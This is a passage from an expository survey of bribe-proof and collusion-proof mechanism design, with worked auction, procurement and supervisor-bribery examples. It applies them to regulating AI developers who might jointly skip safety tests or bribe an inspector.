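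Under further conditions, Ben's payoff cannot depend on Anna's report at all. Her possible types must be connected, meaning that a continuous path of types joins any two of them. There must also be finitely many outcomes, or else the path must be smooth. In the finite case, if Anna reports a type very close to her true one, she is as happy with the resulting outcome and payment as with those she would get by telling the truth. If such a lie raised Ben's payoff, he would pay her to tell it. So no small change in her report can raise his payoff, whichever type she starts from. Since his payoff also cannot jump, it must stay the same along the whole path.

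Finally, if the set of types is rich enough, the mechanism must choose the same outcome and the same payments whatever anyone reports. The set is rich enough if, for any type and any outcome, it contains another type that likes that outcome more relative to every alternative. Suppose Anna's report could change the outcome from red to blue. Ben would have to be indifferent between the two after payments, but he might have a type that likes red a little more, and then he would not be indifferent. *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (Mizukami 2003) reaches the same conclusion with a weaker richness condition, and requires neither finitely many outcomes nor smooth paths.

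The release decision meets all of Schummer's conditions if the developers and the public could each place any value on a release. The principal wants to allow only releases that do more good than harm, but every bribe-proof mechanism either always allows the release or always blocks it. Always allowing it is as bribe-proof as always blocking it, even though the public loses 50 when the release is allowed.

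### Exact compensation

Some mechanisms can respond to reports and still be bribe-proof when the possible types are limited. In one of Schummer's examples, two people in neighbouring offices each have an air conditioner. The second person's is quiet, but the first person's is noisy, and its noise bothers the second person exactly as much as losing 1 unit of money would. Each privately knows how much they value their own cool air. The mechanism lets the second person control the quiet machine and lets the first run the noisy one by paying the second person 1.

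The compensation has to equal the neighbour's loss, which is 1. If it were only 0.6, and the first person valued the cool air at 0.7, he would turn the machine on for a gain of 0.1, and his neighbour would be 0.4 worse off. She could pay him 0.2 to leave it off, and both would be better off. If the compensation were 1.5 and he valued the cool air at 1.3, he would leave the machine off, and she would gain by refunding him 0.3 to turn it on. When the compensation is exactly 1, she does not care what he does and has no reason to bribe him.

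The mechanism works because everyone knows how much money would exactly compensate her for the noise. If her annoyance were part of her private type and could take any value, no fixed payment would always leave her indifferent. Likewise, if everyone knows that a release does exactly 50 of harm to the public, the principal can charge 50 for it and give the money to the public. The public then has no reason to bribe anybody, and the developers cannot profit from the release even by acting together, because it is worth only 20 to them. But developers and regulators rarely know the harm from a release so precisely.

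*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) describes a mechanism in which compensation is exact on average. The principal takes the reports one at a time and calculates how each changes every other participant's expected payoff. Those who gain pay the reporter the amount of their gain, and the reporter compensates those who lose. In the paper's example, three participants each value a project at −6 or 10 with equal probability, and the project goes ahead if at least two of them report 10. Before anyone reports, each has an expected payoff of 3. If the first reports −6, the expected payoffs of the other two fall to 2.5, so the first pays each of them 0.5.

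These payments guarantee an honest participant an average payoff of 3, whatever the others report. The three guarantees add up to 9, the most the project can yield on average, so a coalition cannot raise its expected total while outsiders are honest. This works only if the participants' types are independent and the principal knows how likely each type is. Participants who know each other's types can still gain by lying. Suppose all three value the project at −6, and the principal averages the payments over every order in which the reports could come. Honest reports then lead to no payments, but a participant who knows the others' types can collect 6 by reporting 10.

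### Equal stakes

Schummer's other example needs no payments. Voters choose a point on a line, and each loses 1 for every unit between the chosen point and their own ideal. The mechanism picks the median of their reported ideals. If the ideals are 2, 5 and 9, it picks 5. The voter at 9 could bribe the voter at 5 to report 7. That would move the result 2 units closer to the briber's ideal but 2 units further from the other voter's, so there is no gain to share.

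Small changes to the example make bribes profitable:

- **Whole numbers only.** Suppose the median voter's ideal is 5.4 and the result must be a whole number. A switch from 5 to 6 costs that voter only 0.2, but it is worth 1 to the voter at 9.
- **Unequal stakes.** If the median voter loses only 0.5 per unit while the others still lose 1, any bribe between 0.5 and 1 per unit benefits both sides.
- **Smooth losses.** Suppose each voter's loss is the square of the distance. A move from 5 to 5.1 costs the median voter 0.01, and the voter at 9 gains 0.79.

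Real voters are unlikely to care equally strongly about every step, so the original mechanism is mainly of theoretical interest.

### Fixed prices

If two people are willing to pay 10 and 9 for an item, a second-price auction sells it to the first for 9. Before the auction, the first could pay the second to bid only 1, which would lower her price by 8. A bribe could not lower her price if the seller had fixed it in advance, because nobody else's bid would affect what she pays.

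Goldberg and Hartline prove that fixed prices are the only protection of this kind in a large class of problems. In these problems, each participant either gets what they want or does not, and privately knows what it is worth to them. The mechanism never pays participants and never charges them more than they bid. A mechanism is *t*-truthful if no coalition of up to *t* members can increase its total payoff by lying, whatever outsiders bid. Goldberg and Hartline show that a mechanism is 2-truthful only if it makes each participant a take-it-or-leave-it offer at a price that does not depend on anyone's bid. Such a mechanism also resists larger coalitions, so protecting against pairs restricts the principal's choice of mechanism as much as protecting against coalitions of every size.

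Their proof, like Schummer's, uses the fact that a small lie barely lowers the liar's payoff. Suppose Anna lies about her value, and divide the lie into *k* equal steps. At each step, Ben gains no more than Anna would lose by misreporting her value by that one step. These losses add up to at most 1/*k* times the size of the lie times the change in her chance of winning. Since *k* can be as large as we like, Ben cannot gain from the lie.

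Fixed prices can be expensive for a seller who does not know what buyers will pay. If all values lie between 1 and *h* and supply is unlimited, a fixed-price mechanism may earn as little as 1/ln *h* of what the best single price would have earned in hindsight. With values between 1 and 1,000, that is about a seventh. Goldberg and Hartline therefore suggest mechanisms that resist collusion with high probability instead of always. The seller counts how many bidders would pay each possible price, rounds these counts to a randomly placed grid, and chooses a price using the rounded counts. A few colluders can rarely change a large count enough to alter its rounded value. Their chance of profiting is roughly proportional to the ratio of colluders to winners, so this method also works well only when winners far outnumber colluders.

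Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, finds a similar result for a buyer who wants many identical units from several suppliers. If suppliers can exchange money and units after the sale, the only collusion-proof mechanism offers everyone the same fixed price per unit and lets each supply as much as it likes. A price that depended on suppliers' reports would give them a reason to bribe each other to misreport. If prices differed between suppliers, one with a low price could pass its units to one with a high price, who would sell them to the buyer. The buyer can add lump-sum payments or charges, as long as they do not depend on the reports.

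If suppliers cannot pay each other or exchange units, the buyer has a little more freedom. She can offer a high price if many suppliers take part and lower it when some drop out. Suppose she offers two suppliers 60 each for one unit, but only 40 if one refuses. A supplier with a cost of 61 refuses, and the other, with a cost of 30, sells at 40 for a profit of 10. The first supplier could keep the price at 60 by staying in, but it would lose 1, so the mechanism is group strategy-proof. A bribe of 5 from the other supplier would make staying in profitable. Hagen also proves that group strategy-proof mechanisms cannot guarantee that the cheapest suppliers do the work, and that those with voluntary participation buy nothing when costs are high enough. The extra freedom may not be worth much, because if suppliers' costs are independent and follow the same distribution, a buyer who values every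 unit equally does at least as well with a single fixed price as with any such list of prices.

Fixed prices also work less well when supply is limited. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) considers a seller with a fixed number of identical items who allocates them at random among those who bid above the posted price. Colluders who do not want an item at that price can bid anyway and pass any item they win to a partner who does. This doesn't change the price or the seller's revenue, but it makes honest bidders less likely to get an item.

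### Trust, money and knowledge

Schummer assumes that the two parties to a bribe trust each other completely, and describes this as the principal's worst case. Without trust or enforcement, Ben may refuse to pay after Anna has lied, or Anna may take the money and report honestly. A principal who keeps reports secret makes such deals harder, since Ben cannot check what Anna said. But the two developers in the pivot example need very little trust, because neither would gain by going back on the plan, and the same is true of Anna and Ben in the bridge example.

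Schummer's theorems still hold if most of the bribe is lost in transfer, as long as some fixed share of it arrives. A small enough lie barely hurts the liar, so even a small remainder can make up for it. Taxes, legal fees and laundering costs would therefore not prevent bribery in a mechanism that responds to reports, unless they stopped payments altogether or added a fixed cost to each one.

Under the theorems, a mechanism also counts as vulnerable if a bribe would pay for even one combination of types. A pair can use that opportunity only if they recognise it. Some pivot-like mechanisms are safe against pairs who do not know one another's types, but ignorance does not always prevent bribery. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* (Eső and Schummer, 2002) studies two bidders who do not know each other's values, one of whom can pay the other to bid zero. When the size of the bribe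 is fixed, there is always an equilibrium in which bidders with high values offer the bribe and bidders with low values accept it. These groups overlap, so the bidder who accepts the bribe sometimes values the item more than the one who offers it.

There is also an equilibrium without bribes, but Eső and Schummer consider it implausible. It requires a bidder who receives an unexpected offer to believe that it came from someone who hardly wanted the item, even though such a person would lose money by making the offer.

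### Fewer types or more information

The constancy theorems depend on a path from one type to another, which lets a large lie be broken into tiny ones. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer, 2015) removes the path by allowing only two possible costs, low and high. Suppose the supplier from the introduction, whose cost was either 40 or 60, competes with a second supplier of the same kind. The buyer chooses whichever reports the lower cost, breaks ties by a fixed order, and pays the midpoint, 50. A low-cost supplier gains 10 if chosen, and a high-cost supplier loses 10. The two suppliers can never increase their combined gain by lying. If both have the same cost, a lie can only move the gain or loss from one to the other. If their costs differ, honest reports already give the job to the supplier that gains from it.

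The buyer pays for this protection. When both costs are high, one supplier has to sell at a loss, so neither would join voluntarily unless the buyer also paid each of them 10 for taking part. That brings her total to 70, compared with the 60 she would pay by offering one supplier a fixed price. The suppliers keep the whole benefit of the better choice. The method also fails in more complex settings. For a single item, it works with three possible costs but not with four. When the buyer needs to purchase a path through a network where several suppliers each own a link, it fails with three possible costs or with coalitions of three.

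A principal can also ask participants to report their coalitions as well as their types, as in later mechanisms that Hagen cites. These mechanisms work if each participant belongs to one fixed coalition, even when the principal does not know which one. They would not help against a developer that makes one side contract with a rival and another with an inspector.

Kudva and colleagues use a machine-learning classifier to predict who is colluding, rather than relying on colluders to identify themselves. The classifier could be trained on bids from earlier auctions. The mechanism sets the price using only bids from the presumed honest bidders, so that no winner can lower the price by bidding less. Those bidders get the first chance to buy, and suspected colluders can buy whatever is left at the same price. If the classifier is always right, honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone, including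 the colluders acting as a group. If it makes mistakes, honesty is still dominant for bidders who are not colluding, but the colluders may profit.

Kudva and colleagues find that mistaking honest bidders for colluders does more harm than missing some colluders. An honest bidder whom the classifier suspects goes to the back of the queue, and the seller loses a reliable bid for setting the price. Their guarantees hold even if the colluders can see every bid and know whom the classifier suspects. But the classifier needs a record of past behaviour to learn from, which an auctioneer who sells similar items every week may have. A principal overseeing the first agreement among a few AI developers would have no such record.

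## Collusion among participants with private information

Schummer's bribe-proof rules must withstand even a pair who recognise every profitable bribe. Many colluders know less, and a principal who exploits this can often do much better. In some cases she does as well as she would without collusion.

### A mechanism inside the mechanism

Martimort and Laffont built the standard model of this kind of collusion in 1997. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, extended it to participants whose types are related. Events unfold as follows:

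1. Each participant learns its own type.
2. The principal offers a mechanism. If anyone refuses it, everyone gets what they would have had without it.
3. A third party offers the participants a side contract. If anyone refuses that, they play the principal's mechanism separately.
4. If all accept, they report their types to the third party, which decides what each will tell the principal and what they will pay one another.
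5. The principal acts on the reports, and everyone makes the agreed payments.

The third party does not know anyone's type. It tries to maximise the participants' total payoff, and it has no money of its own, so the side payments must add up to zero. Few real cartels have such an organiser, but Laffont and Martimort use it as a stand-in for the bargaining and repeated dealings from which collusion usually grows. It also saves them from working out what a participant would reveal about itself by proposing a deal. They assume the side contract is enforceable, even though no court would uphold it, because they want to know the most a coalition could achieve.

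Like the principal, the third party has to get participants to reveal their private information. Suppose two suppliers agree that whichever has the lower cost will take a contract and compensate the other. A supplier that expects to take the contract will exaggerate its cost to pay less compensation. To get honest answers, the coalition must leave its low-cost members an information rent, paid out of what the collusion earns. If a manipulation earns less than the rents it requires, the coalition cannot carry it out.

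Laffont and Martimort's collusion-proofness principle narrows the principal's search, much as the revelation principle does. She can consider only mechanisms under which the third party cannot make the coalition better off by offering a side contract. This is because, for any mechanism and the side contract participants would adopt in response, she can write a new mechanism that takes honest reports, changes them as the coalition would have, and includes the side payments. Everyone then gets what they got before. If a further side contract could make the coalition better off, the third party could have combined it with the original one and offered the combination at the start.

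The best mechanism of this kind may be worse for the principal than the best one she could use if collusion were impossible. In Martimort and Laffont's model, collusion does not make her worse off if she may pay participants differently and their types are independent, meaning that a participant can learn nothing about the others' types from its own. In the later model, which has two participants with correlated types, collusion does make her worse off.

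### Selling the job to the suppliers

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, found a simple reason why preventing collusion can cost the principal nothing, and showed that this result holds far more widely. In their opening example, a buyer needs one unit of a good from either of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other's, and only that supplier knows it. The buyer values the good at more than 2, so she always wants it. If the suppliers cannot collude, she can do no better than a second-price auction, in which the lower bidder wins and receives the higher bid. Bidding its true cost is a dominant strategy for each supplier, and the average price is 2/3.

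Collusion pushes the price up to 1. Before the official auction, the suppliers hold their own, in which each offers to pay the other for the right to bid without competition. A supplier with cost *θ* offers (1 − *θ*)/3. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the offers are about 0.23 and 0.13, so the first supplier pays the second 0.23. The second then bids 1 in the official auction, and the first sells at that price, for a profit of 0.47 after this payment. Honest bidding would have given the first supplier 0.3 and the second nothing. The suppliers' private information does not prevent collusion here, because the supplier with the lower cost always makes the higher offer in their own auction.

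The buyer can defeat this cartel by changing who pays whom. The lower bidder still wins the job, but the buyer now pays 2/3 to the losing bidder, who must pay the winner's bid to the winner. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost *θ* bids 1/2 + *θ*/3. With costs of 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The higher-cost supplier receives 2/3 from the buyer, passes on 0.6 and keeps about 0.07. The lower-cost supplier does the job and makes a profit of 0.3.

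The buyer pays 2/3 whatever the suppliers bid. Together the suppliers keep 2/3 minus the cost of the one who does the job. The auction already gives the job to the supplier with the lower cost, so no joint lie can increase their total. Together they are the residual claimant, the party that keeps whatever is left after everyone else has received a fixed amount. Che and Kim point out that the buyer could equally well pay 2/3 to a consortium of the two suppliers and let it organise the work.

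### A constant payoff for the principal

Che and Kim's first theorem generalises the example. Let *θ* be the full list of reports, *q*(*θ*) the decision that follows, *v*(*q*(*θ*)) the value of that decision to the principal, and *tᵢ*(*θ*) her payment to participant *i*. Assume that types are independent and that participants are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about their average payoff. Then for any average payoff *V* that the principal could get without collusion, there is a mechanism that takes the same decisions after honest reports, gives everyone a reason to join and be honest, and satisfies

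*t*₁(*θ*) + … + *tₙ*(*θ*) = *v*(*q*(*θ*)) − *V* for every *θ*.

The principal's payoff, which is the value of the decision minus her payments, always equals *V*. If participants steer her towards a decision worth 5 less to her, she pays them 5 less. Che and Kim call the mechanism robustly collusion-proof because she does not need to know who organises the coalition, whose interests it favours or whether its members can pass work to one another afterwards.

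The difficult part is to fix the total while keeping each participant honest. In the ordinary second-price auction, a supplier with cost *θ*₁ receives (1 − *θ*₁²)/2 on average. The buyer can pay each supplier this average for its own report and charge it the corresponding average for the other's report. If she also adds 1/3 to each payment, the first supplier receives

1/3 + (1 − *θ*₁²)/2 − (1 − *θ*₂²)/2,

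and the two payments always add up to 2/3. With costs of 0.3 and 0.6, they are about 0.47 and 0.20. A supplier cannot influence the charge for its rival's report. Because the costs are independent, it also expects the same average charge, 1/3, whatever its own cost is. Its average payment for each possible report is therefore the same as in the original auction, and so are its incentives. Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, but it is the best policy on average if the other supplier is honest. When the value of the decision to the principal varies, Che and Kim also give each participant a share of that value.

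In the procurement example, the buyer and the suppliers agree about who should do the job, but often the principal wants a decision that the coalition would like to change. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (Pavlov, 2008) describes a seller with one item, which she does not value herself, and two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Without collusion, she earns the most by keeping the item unless a bidder values it at 1/2 or more, which gives her an average revenue of 5/12.

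The seller can apply Che and Kim's method by charging each bidder a fixed fee of 5/24 and letting the two settle everything else through payments to each other. The rules still leave the item unsold when both values are below 1/2. Because the fees are the same whether or not the item is sold, the bidders would prefer that one of them always get it, which would raise its average value to them from 7/12 to 2/3.

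The bidders cannot afford to always give the item to whoever values it more. If they did, and no bidder could expect a loss from the whole arrangement, honest reporting would require average information rents of 1/3, but the bidders have only 2/3 − 5/12 = 1/4 to share after the fees. Under the seller's rule, the rents are just 1/6, exactly what remains of 7/12 after the fees. The seller chose her rule because it leaves the most money after rents, so a coalition that owes her that full amount has too little left to pay the rents that any other rule would require.

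### When one participant's type reveals another's

If participants can't collude, a principal can exploit the correlation between their types by making each participant's payment depend on the others' reports. Suppose a buyer needs one part from each of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is 40 or 60 with equal probability, and the two costs match 80% of the time. The buyer pays 40 to a supplier that reports a cost of 40. A supplier that reports 60 receives 70 if the other also reports 60, but only 20 if the other reports 40.

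A supplier with a cost of 60 that reports it honestly receives 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 on average, which just covers its cost. If a supplier with a cost of 40 claims 60, its report will probably differ from the other's, and it receives only 30 on average, less than its cost. Both suppliers therefore report honestly and earn no rent. The buyer pays an average of 100 for the two parts, compared with 120 if she simply offered 60 for each. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a principal can eliminate rent this way with any correlation, however small.

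The suppliers can exploit this scheme by colluding. If both always report 60, each receives 70, and the buyer pays 140. They do not have to tell each other their costs, since the plan is the same whatever those are. The buyer loses more when costs are less correlated, because the bets must be larger. If the costs matched only 51% of the time, she would have to pay a supplier that reported 60 at least 550 when the other report matched and charge it at least 450 when it didn't, so the colluders would collect at least 550 each.

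In Laffont and Martimort's model, a government decides how much of a public good to provide for two residents, each of whom places either a high or a low value on it. Once the government has to guard against joint lies, it can no longer use such large rewards and penalties. It must leave a rent to residents with high values, and it provides less than the efficient amount unless both values are high. As the correlation approaches zero, the government's best policy approaches the one for independent types, where collusion does no harm. In *Collusion-Proof Mechanism Design in Two-Agent Nonlinear Pricing Environments*, Meng and Tian (2014) find that a monopolist with two buyers of correlated types also loses from collusion. If the buyers can also resell to each other, some of the loss remains even as a positive correlation approaches zero.

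With three or more participants, Che and Kim can usually remove the cost. Their mechanism for correlated types must give each participant the same average payment as the original mechanism after every report, honest or dishonest, and it must also fix the total. With two participants who each have two possible types, the principal chooses 8 payments, which must satisfy 12 equations. If she adds a third participant with three possible types, she chooses 36 payments, which must satisfy 29 equations. These counts don't prove that a solution exists, but a result by Grigory Kosenok and Sergei Severinov confirms that one does for almost every pattern of correlation if there are at least four participants, or three of whom at least one has more than two types. The principal can then leave no rent to anyone, even though they may all collude. This result does not cover a coalition of only two members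 of a larger group.

### Charging the developers for the harm

Che and Kim's payment identity suggests a mechanism for the two AI developers. The principal acts for the public, so the value of each outcome to her is the public's loss with a minus sign. If *V* is 0, the developers together must always pay exactly what the public loses. Let each pay half, and let the public receive the money. The developers' payoffs become:

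| | C (hold) | R (race) | H (drop tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C (hold)** | 3, 3 | −3, 1 | −1, −3 |
| **R (race)** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 | 3, −3 |
| **H (drop tests)** | −3, −1 | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |

(C,C) gives the two developers 6 in total, and no other cell gives them more than 0. They would therefore choose it even if they could sign any side contract and make any payments to each other. It is also a Nash equilibrium, since a developer that races while the other holds gets 1 instead of 3. The race is still an equilibrium too, but developers who can talk have a strong reason to leave it. The public, after compensation, gets 0 in every cell.

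The principal needs to know the public's loss but not the developers' gains. This is useful because the developers know their own gains better than she does. It also means the mechanism does not forbid dropping the tests. If (H,H) were worth 9 to each developer instead of 5, they would drop the tests, pay 5 each and still be better off than under (C,C). The public would be no worse off, provided money can make up for the harm.

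The developers may be unable to pay that much. If the most each can pay is below 2, dropping the tests becomes profitable again, as it is under a flat fine below 2.

A threshold of 2 is fairly modest. The two developers would pay 4 in total, far less than the public's loss of 10, because deterrence only requires taking away the extra profit from the harmful deal. But this assumes the loss is certain. Suppose instead that dropping the tests brings a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the public 1,000, so the average loss is still 10. Each developer would then have to pay 200 after a disaster to face an average penalty of 2. If each had assets of only 100, the average penalty would be at most 1, and they would drop the tests. A fine would also fail to deter them if the disaster would leave nobody to collect it.

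### Risk, money and commitment

Even in the procurement example, the suppliers need money in reserve. If both have a cost of 0.9, the winner bids 0.8 and loses 0.1 on the job. The loser receives 2/3, pays out 0.8 and loses 0.13. The suppliers join because they do not expect to lose money on average. Che and Kim acknowledge that risk-averse participants would demand a premium for this risk, and that participants short of cash might be unable to pay an entry fee.

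Collusion can cost the principal nothing extra even when participants cannot be made to bear large losses. In *Failure to Collude in the Presence of Asymmetric Information*, Jeon (2005) studies a firm with two divisions that make complementary parts, have correlated costs and can walk away rather than accept a loss. Because they can walk away, the firm cannot use large bets to take all their rent, so it must leave them some even without collusion. If each division knows only its own costs, collusion does not add to the firm's costs. The firm is still worse off than it would be if the divisions could bear large losses and could not collude.

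The principal must also keep to her own rules. When the two suppliers bid 0.6 and 0.7, she can work out that their costs are 0.3 and 0.6. She would then like to cancel the auction and offer the cheaper supplier 0.35. Suppliers who expect this will not reveal their costs. Pavlov's seller, who values the item at nothing, is similarly tempted to sell it cheaply rather than keep it if nobody meets her conditions. A government that has promised to charge developers for public harm may hesitate to bankrupt a company it depends on. If developers expect it to waive part of the bill, the effect is the same as a lower cap on the payment.

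It is doubtful that AI developers' types are independent. Developers hire from the same pool of people and use similar methods, so one that finds safety testing expensive has reason to think that its rival does too. With two developers, this correlation means that the principal again loses from collusion, as in Laffont and Martimort, if she has to learn their types. She also needs to know how likely each combination of types is, which would be hard to estimate for technology that is changing quickly. The charge for public harm avoids these problems because it depends on what happened to the public, not on what the developers report about themselves.

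### Colluding before joining

In Laffont and Martimort's timeline, participants join the mechanism before they can collude, and Che and Kim's results depend heavily on this order. In the procurement example, the suppliers have already agreed to deliver the good for 2/3 by the time they can talk. If they could talk first, they would refuse whenever both costs were above 2/3, which happens one time in nine.

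Pavlov's seller has the same problem. Bidders who share their values before joining will pay her fees only if at least one of them values the item at more than the 5/12 they must pay in total. Her average revenue then falls from 0.417 to about 0.344. She would earn more from an ordinary second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2. Colluding bidders would pay that price three-quarters of the time, giving her an average of 0.375.

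Pavlov repairs the mechanism by making the bidders pay the seller only when one of them gets the item. A bidder can stay out and pay nothing. If only one bids, that bidder gets the item for 5/9. If both bid, the higher bidder gets the item and pays the bid to the other, who pays the seller 5/9. In equilibrium, bidders stay out if their value is below 1/2, so the seller makes a sale three-quarters of the time and earns 3/4 × 5/9 = 5/12, the same as without collusion.

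The bidders would still like to change the outcome, because when the higher of their two values is between 1/2 and 5/9, they pay more for the item than it is worth to either of them. A cartel could raise their average payoff by agreeing to buy only when one of them values the item at more than 5/9. But a bidder who values the item at 1 expects a payoff of 0.375 without the cartel and only about 0.360 with it. A high-value bidder earns a rent because she could pretend to have a lower value, and that rent shrinks when bidders with lower values get the item less often, as they would under the cartel. She therefore refuses to join, and the cartel cannot form without her.

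This method doesn't always work. Let *θ*\* be the lowest value at which the seller would sell without collusion, Π\* her revenue in that case, *F* the distribution of each bidder's value and *f* its density. Pavlov proves that she can avoid any loss from collusion if and only if

*θ*\* + *F*(*θ*\*)/*f*(*θ*\*) ≥ Π\*/(1 − *F*ⁿ(*θ*\*)).

The left-hand side is the highest price at which the bidders with the most to gain would still want the cartel to buy for someone who values the item at *θ*\*. The right-hand side is the price the seller must charge per sale to earn Π\* on average. In the example, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 5/9.

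The condition fails whenever the best auction without collusion always sells the item. For example, if two bidders' values lie between 10 and 11, competition would bring the seller an average of 10.33. Against a cartel that can also coordinate on staying out, the best mechanism that treats the bidders alike brings her about 10.10, barely more than the 10 she could get by setting a price everyone would accept. Pavlov raises the 10.10 slightly by charging the bidders different prices and offering the cartel a lottery.

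*Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (Che and Kim, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion and adds cases in which only some bidders collude. The seller can avoid any loss from collusion if at least one bidder stays outside the cartel, if there are several cartels, or if the auction that would be best without collusion has a substantial chance of ending without a sale. Otherwise, according to the 2007 working version, the seller does best by sometimes refusing to sell to any member of the cartel.

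Pavlov's result also depends on what happens to a bidder who refuses to join the cartel. He assumes that the others learn nothing from her refusal and compete with her as usual. *Efficient Collusion in Optimal Auctions* (Dequiedt, 2006) assumes instead that the third party can commit the remaining bidder to punish her. With two bidders and two possible values, the cartel then acts like a single buyer who knows both values, and private information no longer protects the seller. If each bidder values an item at 4 or 6 with equal probability, the seller could earn 5 without collusion. A cartel whose members can pass the item on would pay a price of 6 three-quarters of the time and a price of 4 every time, so the seller can earn at most 4.5.

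The seller might try to protect a bidder who refuses by giving good terms to anyone who bids alone, but the cartel could then send only one bidder and use those terms itself. Dequiedt also uses two types instead of Pavlov's continuous range, but considers the difference in what happens after a refusal more important. *Modeling collusion as an informed principal problem* finds the same pattern when a participant, rather than a third party, proposes the side contract. The contract that would be best without collusion still works if the participants collude after joining, but fails if they collude beforehand and can punish a refusal. Dequiedt's assumption seems closer to the situation of a few developers who meet repeatedly and can retaliate against one that refuses.

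For the two developers, collusion before joining defeats the charge for public harm even without private information. Without a side contract, both expect to race and get 1 if either refuses to join, so each accepts a mechanism that leads to (C,C) and pays 3. But if they can first agree to stay out together and drop their tests, they get 5 each. To persuade them to join, the public would have to pay each of them at least 2. It would then be 4 worse off than if everyone had held back, though still better off than in the race or at (H,H). A law that makes developers liable without their consent would avoid this payment, as long as they could not escape it by moving elsewhere.

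### Cartels that cannot pay their members

Antitrust authorities may be able to stop rivals from paying one another even if they cannot stop them from coordinating. Without such payments, a cartel has only crude ways of sharing its gains. For example, two bidders facing no minimum price can both bid zero and have the item assigned at random.

Such a lottery gives a bidder who values the item at 1 an average payoff of 1/2. In an honest second-price auction, she would always win and pay the other bidder's value. She would gain 1/3 on average and prefer the lottery if that value averages 2/3, but would gain 2/3 and refuse the lottery if it averages 1/3. When high values are more common than low ones, every type of bidder prefers the lottery.

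*Weak Cartels and Collusion-Proof Auctions* (Che, Condorelli and Kim, 2018) studies cartels whose members cannot pay one another. Both the efficient auction and the auction that would earn the most without collusion are vulnerable to such a cartel unless every bidder's distribution of values is concave, meaning that higher values are never more likely than lower ones. If the bidders' values follow the same distribution with a single peak, the seller should hold a standard auction with a minimum bid and, if nobody meets it, negotiate with the bidders one after another.

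A ban on payments would do little to stop the two developers from dropping their tests together, since both gain equally.

### When colluders can check one another's information

Colluders sometimes have better ways of learning each other's types than asking, such as sharing accounts, exchanging staff or inspecting each other's work. If they can verify what they tell one another, they no longer have to pay information rents.

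A principal whose payments satisfy Che and Kim's identity loses nothing if the participants have already joined. Pavlov's bidders could now always avoid wasting the item after paying their fixed fees, but the seller would still receive 5/12. As Jeon notes, Martimort and Laffont's result that the principal loses nothing to collusion when types are independent still holds in their original model. The charge for public harm also still works, since it never relied on the developers' ignorance.

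Pavlov's protection against collusion before joining fails when bidders know each other's values. They can stay out when neither values the item at more than the price, and a high-value bidder can no longer demand a rent for revealing her type. The seller in effect faces one buyer, so her best price is about 0.58 and her average revenue is about 0.385 instead of 0.417.

With two participants and correlated types, how much the participants' ignorance of each other's types limits collusion depends on the strength of the correlation. In Laffont and Martimort's model, if the correlation is weak, the government does no worse when the residents can verify each other's values, because their ignorance did little to restrain collusion. If the two values almost always match, the residents' ignorance helps the government a great deal. The government can cancel the project whenever the reports differ,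 which rarely happens when both residents report honestly, and so come close to the efficient outcome while leaving the residents almost no rent.

A pair with different values would like to avoid the cancellation by reporting the same value. But if the coalition promised to make such pairs' reports match, residents with high values would have more reason to claim low ones to the third party. Keeping them honest would cost the coalition more than it would gain by avoiding the occasional cancellation. If residents can verify each other's values, they don't have this problem, so the government must provide the same amount when the reports differ as when both are low. It then loses much of the benefit of asking residents for their values. When its divisions' costs have a strong positive correlation, Jeon's firm also depends on the divisions not knowing each other's costs.

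A safety agreement may give developers a way to verify each other's information. If two developers let each other inspect their testing so that both can trust the agreement, each also learns roughly how much the other would save by dropping the tests.

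## Supervisors who can be bribed

Charging the developers for public harm works only if the principal can find out what they did. If they quietly drop their tests, the harm may not appear for years. The principal could send an outside inspector, so the developers would not have to open their work to each other. But the developers can offer the inspector part of what they would save if he reported nothing.

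### Principal, supervisor and agent

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analyses this problem in an organisation with three levels. The agent does the work. The supervisor sees more of that work than the principal can, and reports on it. The principal sets the rewards for both. In one of Tirole's examples, the principal is a shareholder, the supervisor is a manager and the agent is a worker. In another, they are the economics profession, a PhD adviser and a PhD student.

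If nobody can make secret payments, the principal can pay the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, so the principal can base the agent's pay on his report. Secret payments can make the supervisor useless. In one of Tirole's cases, a factory worker makes pieces, and an engineer tests a sample and reports how many are faulty. The owner sees only that the pieces arrived. She would like to pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults, but the worker would then bribe the engineer to report fewer. Rewarding the engineer for finding faults does not help. If he and the worker earn more in total when he reports few faults, he will always report few. If they earn more in total when he reports many, they have no reason to avoid making faulty pieces.

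The owner does better if she eventually sees a result that depends on quality, such as customers' complaints, because she can tie the engineer's pay to it. This gives him a reason to be strict with the worker. If the result captures everything she cares about and the engineer does not mind risk, she can make him the residual claimant and lose nothing to collusion.

The engineer's report is soft information, because he can make it up. Much of the later literature follows Tirole's 1986 version of the model, in which information is hard. A supervisor with hard information can hide evidence but cannot forge it. For example, a police officer may be able to lose a drunk driver's blood sample but not produce an incriminating one from a sober driver.

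### The price of an honest report

When the supervisor has hard evidence, the principal can pay the supervisor to report it. The reward must at least match the largest bribe the agent would pay to keep the evidence hidden, which is what the agent gets without the report minus what it gets with the report.

This can use up everything the principal hoped to save. In the earlier example, a buyer must have a part from a supplier whose cost is either 40 or 60. She now hires an inspector who can sometimes prove that the cost is 40. She pays the supplier 60 without proof and 40 with it, so a low-cost supplier would pay the inspector up to 20 to suppress the proof, and she must offer him 20 to disclose it. The part then costs her 40 + 20 = 60, the same as without an inspector. She saves money only if a bribe is worth less to the inspector than it costs the supplier. If the supplier can bribe him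 only with favours worth half what they cost, a reward of 10 is enough and the part costs her 50.

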